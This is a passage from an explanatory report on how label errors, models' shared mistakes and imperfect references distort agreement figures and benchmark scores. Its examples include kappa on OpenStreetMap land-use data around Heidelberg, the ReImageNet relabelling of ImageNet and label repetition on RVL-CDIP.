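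Different models often make the same mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) provides the most recent measurement, based on three models' answers to MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Shuffling the answers, so that the comparison was between unrelated questions, lowered the figure to 26–27%. The formula above gives one third for four-option questions.

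The same pattern appears in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

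These studies count mistakes against the stored labels, however, which can exaggerate the overlap. If a label is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. Suppose 3.3% of the labels on a four-option test are wrong, as in Northcutt and colleagues' average, and two models with fully independent errors are each right 95% of the time. On the questions marked wrong for both models, they would give the same answer about 89% of the time. For two models that are right 70% of the time, the figure would be about 40%. Wrong labels may therefore explain some of the overlap, including part of the finding that better models share more mistakes.

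Flawed questions are unlikely to explain all the agreement between models on wrong answers. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. Among the ten hardest questions, the researchers attributed only one failure to a flawed question, which had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Two other questions were unfair because they referred to a document the models had not received. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

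Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a stronger reference, the majority view of 100 people on each item. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. To express the overlap as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

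effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When the nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine unanimous independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

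Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on three datasets, about twice what the models' answers were worth. Some of that advantage may come from using the human majority as the reference, because any reading that the models share and most people reject then counts as a shared error.

Correlations between pairs can understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Some of the stored answers to those 17 problems may be wrong, but there are too few problems to tell how much that matters.

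Shared mistakes also distort the scores of the models being tested. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the labels and scored the others against them. Models less accurate than the labelling model scored too high because they received credit for making the same mistakes. More accurate models scored too low because they lost points where they were right and the labelling model was wrong.

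### Agreement against a label

Auditors also use agreement between models to look for wrong labels, by flagging items on which several models give the same answer and the stored label differs. How many of the flags are right depends on the base rate of label errors. Let e be the share of wrong labels, m the chance that two models both give the right answer, and w the chance that they both give the same wrong answer. If label errors are unrelated to the difficulty of the items, the share of flags that point to a wrong label is roughly:

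em / (em + (1 − e)w)

If two models are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions, their errors are independent, and 3.3% of the test's labels are wrong, then m is 0.81 and w is 0.0033, so about 89% of the flags are right. If the models' errors instead have Kohli's correlation of 0.391, and the models choose the same wrong option in 70% of the cases where both fail, then m is about 0.845 and w about 0.032, and only 48% of the flags are right. With the same correlated errors but 20% of the labels wrong, about 87% of the flags would be right.

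Published audits vary about as widely. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the label. An automatic checker judged the label wrong in 23.8% of 998 flagged questions and right in 65.4%, with most of the rest uncertain. Two people reviewed a sample of 50 of these verdicts and confirmed 46, so most of the flags came from mistakes that the models shared.

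*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports the opposite result for two sets of summaries, where each label records whether a summary contains unsupported claims. When two models agreed on a label that differed from the original, human reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one set and 87% in the other. The original labels may have contained more errors than those of the cybersecurity tests. The labels also have only two values, so two models that both reject a label must choose the same alternative, and their agreement on it adds no further evidence.

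In the MMStar audit, the models unanimously chose an answer other than the stored one on 134 questions, or 8.9% of the test. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* treats these as candidates for human review and does not count them as label errors.

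## Missing labels, wrong labels and kappa

A source can disagree with a reference because its label is wrong or because it has no label. Many agreement figures count both failures alike, although they matter to different users. The second premise is that a high figure means the labels are right, so an auditor has to distinguish the two failures. This is hard for land-use maps because volunteers have often mapped only part of a region.

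### Unmapped farmland around Heidelberg

Dorn, Törnros and Zipf (2015), in *Quality Evaluation of VGI Using Authoritative Data*, compared OSM with Germany's official landscape model for about 1,300 square kilometres around Heidelberg and Mannheim. They wanted land-use data for a project on mental health and hoped OSM could replace the official data, which cost money. Both datasets dated from spring 2014, and the state mapping agency updates the official model at least twice a year, so neither dataset was much older than the other.

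OSM had 52 categories in the region and the official model had 46. Dorn and colleagues sorted them by hand into 15 shared classes and put everything without a counterpart into a class called "unknown". That class covered 1.49% of the area in the official model and 25.3% in OSM. Volunteers had recorded nothing for 95% of the unknown land in OSM.

Because the data are areas, the confusion matrix counts hectares where the earlier examples counted places. The table gives six of the classes.

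| Class | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| Rivers | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| Cemeteries | 77.7% | 97.2% |
| Recreation areas | 57.8% | 62.3% |
| Farmland | 45.9% | 94.8% |
| Locks | 12.0% | 97.7% |

The official model contains about 52,300 hectares of farmland. OSM labels about 24,000 of them as farmland and misses the other 28,300. It also labels about 1,300 hectares as farmland that the official model classifies as something else. OSM is therefore reliable for checking whether a mapped field really is a field, but its mapped fields add up to less than half of the region's farmland.

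Recreation areas have both missing and wrong labels. OSM misses 42% of them, and 38% of what it shows as recreation has a different official class. Dorn and colleagues suggest that volunteers can easily recognise forests and rivers in aerial photographs, but that sports grounds are harder because they may combine several kinds of surface. The figure for locks reflects a difference in definitions. The official model counts the land around a lock as part of it and OSM does not, so the volunteers may not have overlooked any locks.

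Larger cities had gaps too. In four German metropolitan areas, volunteers had mapped land use on more than half of the ground, and accuracy against the Urban Atlas again varied by land type.

### Agreement beyond chance

Dorn and colleagues summed up the whole comparison in a single number, a kappa of 0.61. Kappa adjusts the raw agreement for chance as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

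Chance agreement is how often the sources would agree, on average, if each kept its total for each label but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 when the sources always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

If two sources each label 100 items as A or B and agree on 90 of them, kappa still depends on how common the two labels are.

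| | Both say A | Only the first says A | Only the second says A | Both say B | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Skewed labels | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the balanced case, each source uses each label half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.80. In the skewed case, each source labels 95 items A and 5 items B. Chance agreement is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly more than the observed 0.9, and kappa is about −0.05.

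If the second source in the skewed table is the reference, the first source found none of the reference's five B items, and kappa shows this failure.

Kappa is much less informative about missing labels. Dorn and colleagues attribute the lowest kappa values, in the rural south-east of their region, to unmapped farmland. They also converted both maps to grids of 50-metre and then 20-metre cells to test whether small boundary mismatches were lowering kappa, but it stayed at 0.61.

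Their figures let us estimate how much the blank areas lowered kappa. Farmland makes up about 40% of the official map and 19% of OSM, and forest about 35% of each. Chance agreement is therefore roughly 0.22, and a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 70%. But OSM has a usable class for only 74.7% of the area, so agreement on that part must exceed 90%, and kappa there would be close to 0.9. The volunteers' labels were therefore much better than 0.61 suggests, and kappa was lower mostly because of the land they had not mapped.

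An auditor can make the opposite mistake by reporting only the 0.9. Haklay's 6-metre figure had the same weakness, since it covered only the roads volunteers had drawn.

### Splitting the disagreement in two

Pontius and Millones (2011) examined five versions of kappa in *Death to Kappa* and concluded that these were "useless, misleading and/or flawed" for the practical uses they had seen in satellite mapping. They proposed replacing kappa with two numbers that add up to the total disagreement.

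Quantity disagreement is the part of the disagreement that arises because the two sources use a label a different number of times. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' totals for each label. Allocation disagreement is the remainder, where the totals match but the labels are on the wrong items.

In the invented town with 100 restaurants and shops, the map and the register disagree on 18 places. The map has 40 restaurants and 60 shops, and the register has 50 of each, so quantity disagreement is (10 + 10)/2 = 10 places. The remaining 8 places are allocation disagreement: the four shops that the map labels as restaurants and four of the restaurants that it labels as shops. Swapping the labels between these two groups would correct all eight.

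The split works well for the land around Heidelberg. Unknown land covers about 24 percentage points more of OSM than of the official map, and farmland covers about 21 points less. By the formula, quantity disagreement accounts for at least 25 of the roughly 30 points of total disagreement. The maps therefore differ mostly in how much land each class covers, and the large "unknown" class suggests that blank areas in OSM are the cause.

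In the invented town, however, quantity disagreement came entirely from wrong labels, because no place was missing from the map. A large value can come from missing labels or from errors that favour one label, and only the full confusion matrix shows which. The split also fails to distinguish the two tables with 90% agreement. In both, the sources have identical totals, so quantity disagreement is zero and allocation disagreement is 10%, although one source misses a tenth of the B items in the first table and all of them in the second. Completeness and correctness for each class show this difference.

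### How much kappa depends on the mix of classes

In *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, Foody (2020) rejects each of seven common arguments for kappa as either wrong or equally true of simpler measures. The best known is that kappa corrects for chance. Foody replies that a map label is either right or wrong, and that map users don't care whether it is right by luck. The correction also treats the reference as a second observer with its own tendency to choose some labels more than others, but in a test of accuracy the reference stands for the truth. If chance instead meant picking each of two classes equally often, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80 in both tables above.

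The other main objection is that kappa varies with prevalence, the share of items that belong to a class. Foody calculates that a two-class map with 95% of its labels right can have a kappa anywhere from −0.026 to 0.900. Some of that range comes from maps that fail completely on one class, but kappa varies with prevalence even when a source is equally accurate on both. If a source labels 90% of the items in each class correctly, kappa is 0.80 when the classes are equally common, 0.59 when the rarer one makes up 10% of the items, 0.43 at 5% and 0.14 at 1%. One benchmark may therefore have a higher kappa than another only because its classes are more evenly mixed.

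That fall still reflects errors that matter to a user. In 1,000 items with a prevalence of 1%, the source finds 9 of the 10 rare items but also puts 99 common ones in the rare class, so only 8% of its rare labels are right. Similarly, in one of Foody's own examples, 47 of the 87 items that a map assigns to the rarer class are wrong. The map has an overall accuracy of 95.1%, a completeness of at least 95% for both classes and a kappa of only 0.592, and Foody presents it as an accurate map that kappa underrates. If the rarer class were the harmful comments in a moderation test, few auditors would call the labels accurate.

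On the usual scale, 0.592 counts as "moderate" agreement. The scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, who divided kappa into these bands:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch labelled ranges of kappa to discuss a single example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four categories by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same category for 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 48% of 69 in New Orleans, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch called the divisions between their bands "clearly arbitrary". Nearly four decades later, Dorn and colleagues used the bands to describe their kappa of 0.61 as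 substantial agreement. That is the lowest value in the "substantial" band, and no one had shown that a map with a kappa of 0.61 is good enough for research on mental health or any other purpose.

### What defenders of kappa reply

Pontius (2000), who later criticized kappa, made one of the best cases for it. He argued that the share of correctly classified cells on a map is hard to interpret because a surprisingly large number can be right by chance, and that an index of agreement has to account for this. San Francisco's housing parcels support his argument, although the base rate alone revealed the problem there.

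Epidemiologists have a different defence of kappa. Random mistakes about who has a disease make the link between the disease and its cause look weaker than it is. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* accepts that kappa depends strongly on prevalence, but concludes that under certain circumstances it can indicate how much such mistakes distort the result. The argument is specific to that use, and nobody has shown that kappa predicts how much label errors distort models' benchmark scores.

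Others would keep the correction for chance but calculate it differently. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes the statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1, a measure that is less sensitive to prevalence. With two labels, its chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the two sources give the first label. For the two tables with 90% agreement, AC1 is 0.80 with balanced labels and 0.89 with skewed ones. AC1 avoids kappa's odd-looking result, but it gives the higher score to the source that misses every B item and so hides a failure that kappa had shown.

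Foody does accept kappa for comparing several people who interpret the same images, because none of them represents the truth. By that reasoning, kappa is better suited to comparing two annotators of a benchmark than to comparing the benchmark's labels with an official answer key.

Geographers have only partly accepted the criticism. In *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment*, Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025) examined 200 articles that cited *Death to Kappa*, which recommended dropping kappa and reporting the components of disagreement. About a quarter of the articles followed both recommendations, a quarter only the first, a quarter only the second, and the rest neither, so about half still used kappa.

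The dispute makes no practical difference for some benchmarks. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, chance agreement is 0.1%, so kappa is almost identical to raw agreement. The dispute matters most for tests with a few classes, one of which is much more common than the others.

### What a test set can leave out

Completeness means something different for a test set, because a map is meant to be an inventory and a test set is a sample. A map of Heidelberg is in error if it omits one of the city's cemeteries, but a set of test photographs doesn't have to include every tiger. An unbalanced or unrepresentative sample can still make a poor test, but comparing its labels with a reference will not reveal that.

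However, an item's labels can be incomplete. Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and the stored label is "computer mouse". The label is correct, but a model that answers "computer keyboard" gets no point even though it is also correct. Valid answers missing from the answer key are the closest counterpart to unmapped farmland, but they are harder to notice because a key with one answer per item looks complete, while unmapped land shows as a gap on the map.

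Kappa requires each piece of land to have a single class, so the land-use comparison also had to reduce several classes to one. Where volunteers had drawn a forest in one piece with a lake inside it, Dorn and colleagues kept the lake and removed that part of the forest. ImageNet's builders also reduced each photograph to one label, but with less care. The label is usually the search term, even if something else dominates the picture.

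### Seven annotators and 50,000 photographs

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabels all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to score models. The new labels, called ReImageNet, came out in August 2026. The original labels give each image one of 1,000 classes, while ReImageNet lists every class that an annotator noticed and includes a box around each object.

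The team trained seven annotators, none of them professional specialists in the subjects. It divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, such as terriers, so that nobody had to keep them all in mind. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through the existing images, consulted sources such as the wildlife site iNaturalist, and wrote a working definition of each class. Annotators needed this step because the class names often didn't match the images. The class "tiger cat", for instance, contained striped domestic cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

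During labelling, the annotators saw suggestions from image-recognition models and could accept or ignore them. The team sometimes gave several annotators the same images without telling them and compared the results. Some corrections took extra research. One snake was originally labelled "Saharan horned viper", but a reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. This confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder, a similar-looking American species.

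At first, the annotators had to mark every visible object, but they kept finding things a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from the surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team therefore limited the task to objects that stand out when someone first sees the picture. Official maps need a similar rule, and the German landscape model sets a minimum size of 0.1 to 1 hectare for most kinds of area. Completeness has no fixed meaning without such a rule, which may be why earlier relabellings found several classes in only 11% to 22% of images, while ReImageNet found them in 33.3%.

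| Result of the relabelling | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original label right, no other class present | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Original label right, other classes also present | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Original label wrong, one valid class | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Original label wrong, several valid classes | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid class in the image | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows make up the roughly 12% of original labels that Volkov and colleagues count as wrong. In almost a third of these cases, the picture shows nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so no label could have been right.

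The published counts are enough to calculate ImageNet's correctness and completeness, as is done for maps. About 88% of the original labels are right, which is the correctness. The annotators found at least 80,000 valid labels in the 50,000 images, and the original key contains about 44,000 of them, so its completeness is at most 55%. This resembles OSM's farmland, where most labels are right but about half are missing. Most of ImageNet's gap comes from allowing only one label per image, since even a flawless key in that format could have reached only about 60%.

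The team is still revising the new labels and is now going through the images a second time, with suggestions from newer multimodal models, which process both pictures and text. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on part of the data that showed why a second pass was worthwhile. Annotators re-examined difficult images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had contradicted the new labels, without knowing which answers came from the model. In about half of the cases, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own.

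### Which models gain from the missing answers

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images with at least one valid class, using both the original labels and the new ones. Under the new labels, any valid class counts as correct. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |
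| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| SigLIP2-g | Trained on images with captions | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 |

Supervised models learn from ImageNet's training images, whose labels came from the same process as the test labels. They can therefore learn which of several objects in an image the label tends to name, and also some of the labelling mistakes. EVA-02's scores show that it did. Its answers matched the original labels on about 43,940 images, but those labels were right for at most 42,570 of them. On the other 1,370 or more, it repeated a wrong label. Under the new labels, those answers no longer count as correct, but about 1,400 valid answers on mislabelled images now do, so its total hardly changed.

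GPT-5.4 gained about 2,450 images. By the same kind of calculation, at least 620 of them, or a quarter, had an original label that was right but incomplete, so the model had lost the point for naming something else in the picture. The rest could be either kind of image, and the published scores don't show how many there are of each.

The new labels may slightly inflate the multimodal models' scores, because the annotators saw suggestions from such models in the second pass. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions can nudge people towards a label. The earlier trial, which covered 625 classes, reported an even larger gain of up to 10.8 points, but part of that gain came from counting every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images without a valid class.

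Accepting any valid class also makes the test more lenient, since an image with six labelled classes has six correct answers. But the models did not do much better on images with many classes, probably because crowded scenes are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored 77.9% on images with one class and 79.0% on those with six or more.

So that each item had one right answer again, Volkov and colleagues also cropped 38,628 image regions, each containing exactly one labelled object. Accuracy on these crops fell to 77.8% for EVA-02 and 65.8% for Gemma 4. EVA-02's lead shrank from about 16 points on whole images under the new labels to 12 points on the crops.

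## When the reference contains errors

The third premise is that the reference is more accurate than the labels and that its errors are independent of theirs. Even ReImageNet's trained annotators changed about half of the difficult labels they rechecked after GPT-4o's answers differed from them. Geographers have studied the effect of such mistakes for longer than machine-learning researchers have, because people who check satellite maps often disagree.

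### How often experts disagree

Reference labels for satellite maps often come from experts who study sharper images of the same places. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (Foody, 2024) collects figures on how well such experts agree. On Antarctic ice shelves, they agreed on average 78% of the time about ponded water and 71% about slush. In a patchy part of the Amazon, average agreement was 86% overall, 92.1% for primary forest and only 48.8% for regrown forest. In another set of images, interpreters found 75% of the eskers (gravel ridges left by glaciers) and missed the others mainly because they were small.

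Foody estimates from these figures that up to 30% of the labels in a reference may be wrong. Map-makers seem to accept this, and one team described a reference with 82.4% accuracy as "satisfying".

If two experts choose between two labels, err independently and agree 78% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each is right less often.

### Independent errors

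Good-practice guides advise map-makers to use a reference that is more accurate than the map. To show that this is not enough, Foody simulated a two-class map that is correct for 85% of the places in each class, a common target in the field. He assessed it against two imperfect references, one 95% accurate and the other 86% accurate.

The effect is largest when one class is rare. Suppose the map shows where forest has disappeared. Let p be the share of places that are really cleared, a the share of each class that the map labels correctly, and r the share of each class that the reference labels correctly. The places that the reference marks as cleared are of two kinds:

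- Really cleared places make up p × r of the total, and the map also marks a share a of them.
- Forested places that the reference has wrong make up (1 − p)(1 − r) of the total. If errors are independent, the map marks only a share 1 − a of them, since it has to make the same mistake by chance.

Judged by this reference, the map's completeness is therefore:

apparent completeness = [p × r × a + (1 − p)(1 − r)(1 − a)] / [p × r + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

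With a perfect reference, r is 1 and the formula reduces to a. The table applies the formula to 10,000 places, of which 100 (1%) are really cleared.

| | Perfect reference | 95% accurate reference | 86% accurate reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the reference marks as cleared | 100 | 590 | 1,472 |
| Of those, really cleared | 100 | 95 | 86 |
| Of those the reference marks, also marked by the map | 85 | 155 | 281 |
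| Apparent completeness | 85% | 26% | 19% |
| Apparent correctness | 5.4% | 9.9% | 17.9% |
| Apparent overall accuracy | 85% | 81.5% | 75.2% |

The map is the same in all three columns. It finds 85 of the 100 cleared places, but appears to find about a quarter of them when checked against the 95% accurate reference. That reference mislabels 5% of the 9,900 forested places as cleared, which is 495 places, or about five times the number really cleared. Most of what the map seems to miss is therefore standing forest. The less accurate reference puts the cleared area at 14.7% of the total, almost 15 times the true figure.

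Independent errors in the reference usually lower apparent accuracy, but in the table they raise apparent correctness. The map marks 1,570 places as cleared, and only 85 of them are. Where the reference mislabels forest as cleared, some of the map's false alarms are counted as correct. With references like these, whose error rates are equal for both classes, apparent correctness rises whenever fewer than half of the map's positive labels are right.

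If the classes were equally common, the 95% accurate reference would lower apparent completeness only from 85% to 81.5%. Reference errors therefore distort apparent completeness most in tests that look for something rare, such as harmful comments.

Benchmark audits face a further difficulty because the labels are often more accurate than the 85% in Foody's simulation. Suppose 3.3% of the labels in a two-label test are wrong, which is Northcutt and colleagues' average, and experts who are right 95% of the time relabel every item. If the errors are independent, the experts will contradict 8.0% of the labels, more than twice the true error rate. The label is wrong in only 39% of these disagreements, compared with 77% if the experts are right 99% of the time. Replacing every contradicted label would therefore make the test worse with the 95% experts and better with the 99% experts.

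### Shared errors

When the reference and the source under test make the same mistakes, the bias usually reverses. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 items, 100 of them in the rarer class. The classifier labels 80% of each class correctly and the reference 90%, so the reference is wrong on 100 items.

If the errors are independent, the classifier is right on 80 of those 100 items, but they count as errors. On the other 20 it makes the same mistake as the reference, so they count as correct. Its apparent accuracy is (800 − 80 + 20)/1,000, or 74%. If the errors overlap completely, the classifier makes all 100 of the reference's mistakes, and its apparent accuracy is (800 + 100)/1,000, or 90%.

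The same reasoning holds for any number of labels and any degree of overlap:

apparent accuracy − true accuracy = e × (share repeated − share right)

Here e is the share of items on which the reference is wrong. The two shares in brackets are how often, on those items, the classifier gives the same wrong label and how often it gives the right one. An imperfect reference therefore raises the classifier's score if the first share is larger than the second. With two labels, this happens when the classifier repeats more than half of the reference's errors. If it repeats fewer than half, its score falls even when the errors are correlated, which is why Foody notes that correlated errors can bias the result in either direction.

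For a rare class, apparent completeness depends heavily on which of the two assumptions is used. In the forest example, true completeness is 85% under both assumptions. The 95% accurate reference gave an apparent completeness of 26% when errors were independent, but it would give 98% if the map repeated all of the reference's mistakes.

Even an excellent reference can distort the result. In another of Foody's simulations, based on published maps of surface water, the reference finds 96.25% of the water and labels 99.98% of the land correctly. When the map and the reference share errors, the map's completeness appears to be nearly 89%, although the true value is 85%. Earlier, Foody (2010), in *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data*, simulated maps of change over time. A 10% error in the reference made completeness appear 18.5% too low when errors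 were independent and 12.3% too high when they were correlated.

His most extreme case is a classifier no better than a coin toss, judged against a reference that is wrong on 30% of items. When their errors overlap completely, the two agree on 80% of items. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which some statisticians recommend because guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1, reaches 0.65. The case is artificial, since a real coin would not repeat the reference's mistakes, but it shows that no choice of measure protects against shared errors.

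### Why independence is hard to secure

Errors tend to be independent when two sources rely on different evidence. A surveyor who visits a wood sees things that a satellite image doesn't show. An expert with a sharper image may still be misled by the same shadow as the map-maker. Benchmark auditors mostly look at the same photograph or read the same question as the original workers. The reverse image search that identified ReImageNet's sidewinder was closer to a field visit, because it used information from outside the photograph.

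OpenStreetMap is not independent of an official dataset if volunteers have copied that dataset into it. In 2007 and 2008 volunteers loaded the US Census Bureau's road data in bulk, and French volunteers later imported land cover from CORINE. Anyone who compares those parts of OSM with the same official dataset will count copied mistakes as agreement. Haklay ran little risk of this when comparing OSM with Ordnance Survey's data, because those data were under copyright and OSM's rules forbade copying from them.

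Reference errors can affect a benchmark at two stages. An auditor compares the labels with a reference, and researchers then use the labels, themselves imperfect, as the reference for evaluating models. Models can also learn the labels' mistakes in training, as the supervised ImageNet models did.

RVL-CDIP, the standard test of document classification, is a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports errors in about 10.5% of the labels, based on a team's review of every page. For 1.5% of the pages, the label is one of several valid ones, which leaves 9.0% with a wrong label. The best accuracy reported for any model is 98.8%, so its predictions differ from the stored labels on only 1.2% of the test pages. If the test pages are like the rest, the model must give the same wrong label as the benchmark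 on at least 7.8% of them, or 87% of the mislabelled pages, and its true accuracy cannot be higher than about 92%.

Larson and Leach also observed the repetition directly. On 1,166 test pages for which the reviewers had found a better category, LayoutLMv3, a widely used model, gave the original label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7%. By the formula above, these pages add about 1.9 percentage points to its score on the 36,446 test pages that have a usable label. The mistakes are easy to learn because they follow a pattern. For example, 84% of the relabelled letters were really memos.

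When the original ImageNet label was wrong, EVA-02 repeated it about as often as it gave a valid answer instead, so its score hardly changed under the new labels.

Language models train on much of the web, where test questions and answers end up, though they seldom train on a benchmark's own training set. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search of very large text collections for benchmark entries. Two older collections contained nothing from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, or from GPQA, but a web crawl from January 2025 contained 10% of the AIME entries and 0.89% of the GPQA entries. This doesn't prove that any particular model learned the answers. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), which covers 47 public models, reports that training on test entries usually raises models' scores without changing their order.

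Corrected labels can help distinguish memorisation from skill. A model that has memorised the published labels should lose accuracy on items whose label has changed, since it will keep giving the old answer. LayoutLMv3 does this. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) applies the same test to leading language models on the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. The evidence suggested that these models agreed with the dictionary experts through skill rather than by repeating the published labels. Shared errors are therefore a risk to check for in each benchmark, which is possible only after some of its labels have been corrected.

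### Two relabellings of ImageNet

Most benchmarks have at most one reference, so nobody can tell how good that reference is. ImageNet's validation images have two relabellings, ReImageNet and the earlier ReaL, which a team led by Lucas Beyer published in 2020. For ReaL, people accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used both relabellings to decide whether each original label was right.

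The original labels have an error rate of 11.1% according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The 11.1% is slightly below the 12% that Volkov and colleagues reported because Guo treats duplicate classes as equivalent and excludes the 2% of images on which an annotator was unsure. The next table covers the 48,912 images that remain.

| | ReaL: original label right | ReaL: original label wrong |
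|---|---|---|
| **ReImageNet: original label right** | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| **ReImageNet: original label wrong** | 2,402 | 3,008 |

The two relabellings agree on 86% of the images, but because most labels are right, they would agree on 77% even if they marked errors at random at these rates. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is about 0.39. Of the 9,858 images that at least one relabelling marks as mislabelled, both mark 3,008 (31%).

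These counts allow a test of the premise that a label is usually wrong when it differs from the reference. ReImageNet rejects 40% of the 7,456 labels that ReaL rejects, so by ReImageNet's standard, most of ReaL's rejections are mistaken. ReaL rejects 56% of the labels that ReImageNet rejects.

ReaL and ReImageNet disagree on 14% of the images. If each image has one correct verdict, at least one of the two relabellings is wrong on each of those images, so their error rates add up to at least 14% and the higher one is at least 7%. That is not far below the 11.1% error rate that ReImageNet gives for the original labels. However, some of the disagreement comes from different rules. ReaL's raters judged a list of proposed classes and accepted none of them for 6% of the images, which Guo names as the main reason why ReaL rejects more labels. ReImageNet's annotators had no fixed list and marked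 whatever stood out.

The 3,008 errors on which both groups of annotators agree are more credible than the others, but the two groups' judgments are not fully independent. Both groups looked at the same pictures with suggestions from models, and a plausible but wrong suggestion could mislead both. ReImageNet's annotators may also share blind spots. Volkov and colleagues note that all seven have a European background and learned about unfamiliar classes, such as the abaya, from online material.

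Guo reports every main result under both relabellings, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of reference. Among images that 66 models all got wrong, the original label is wrong for 61% according to ReImageNet and 69% according to ReaL. Both figures are several times the overall error rate, so the finding that label errors are common among these images holds whichever reference is better.

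### Correcting for a checker's known errors

If the reference's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct for them. Epidemiologists have used the method since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to human judgments of whether a model's answers are right or wrong.

Let the checker's sensitivity be the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the checker accepts this share of its answers:

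r = sensitivity × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (r − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose human checkers accept 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and they accept 78% of a model's answers. The model's true accuracy is then (0.78 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or 80%. Choi and colleagues derive this correction for human checkers but don't test it on data. Their experiments treat the benchmarks' stored answers as correct.

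The same formula gives the true accuracy in Foody's example with 1,000 items. With two labels, a reference that is 90% accurate agrees with 90% of right labels and, if errors are independent, with 10% of wrong ones. An apparent accuracy of 74% therefore becomes (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 80%.

If the errors overlap completely, the apparent accuracy is 90% and the formula adjusts it to 100%, so an analyst would conclude that a classifier with 200 mistakes had none. The correction fails because the reference matches half of the wrong labels, five times as many as the formula assumes.

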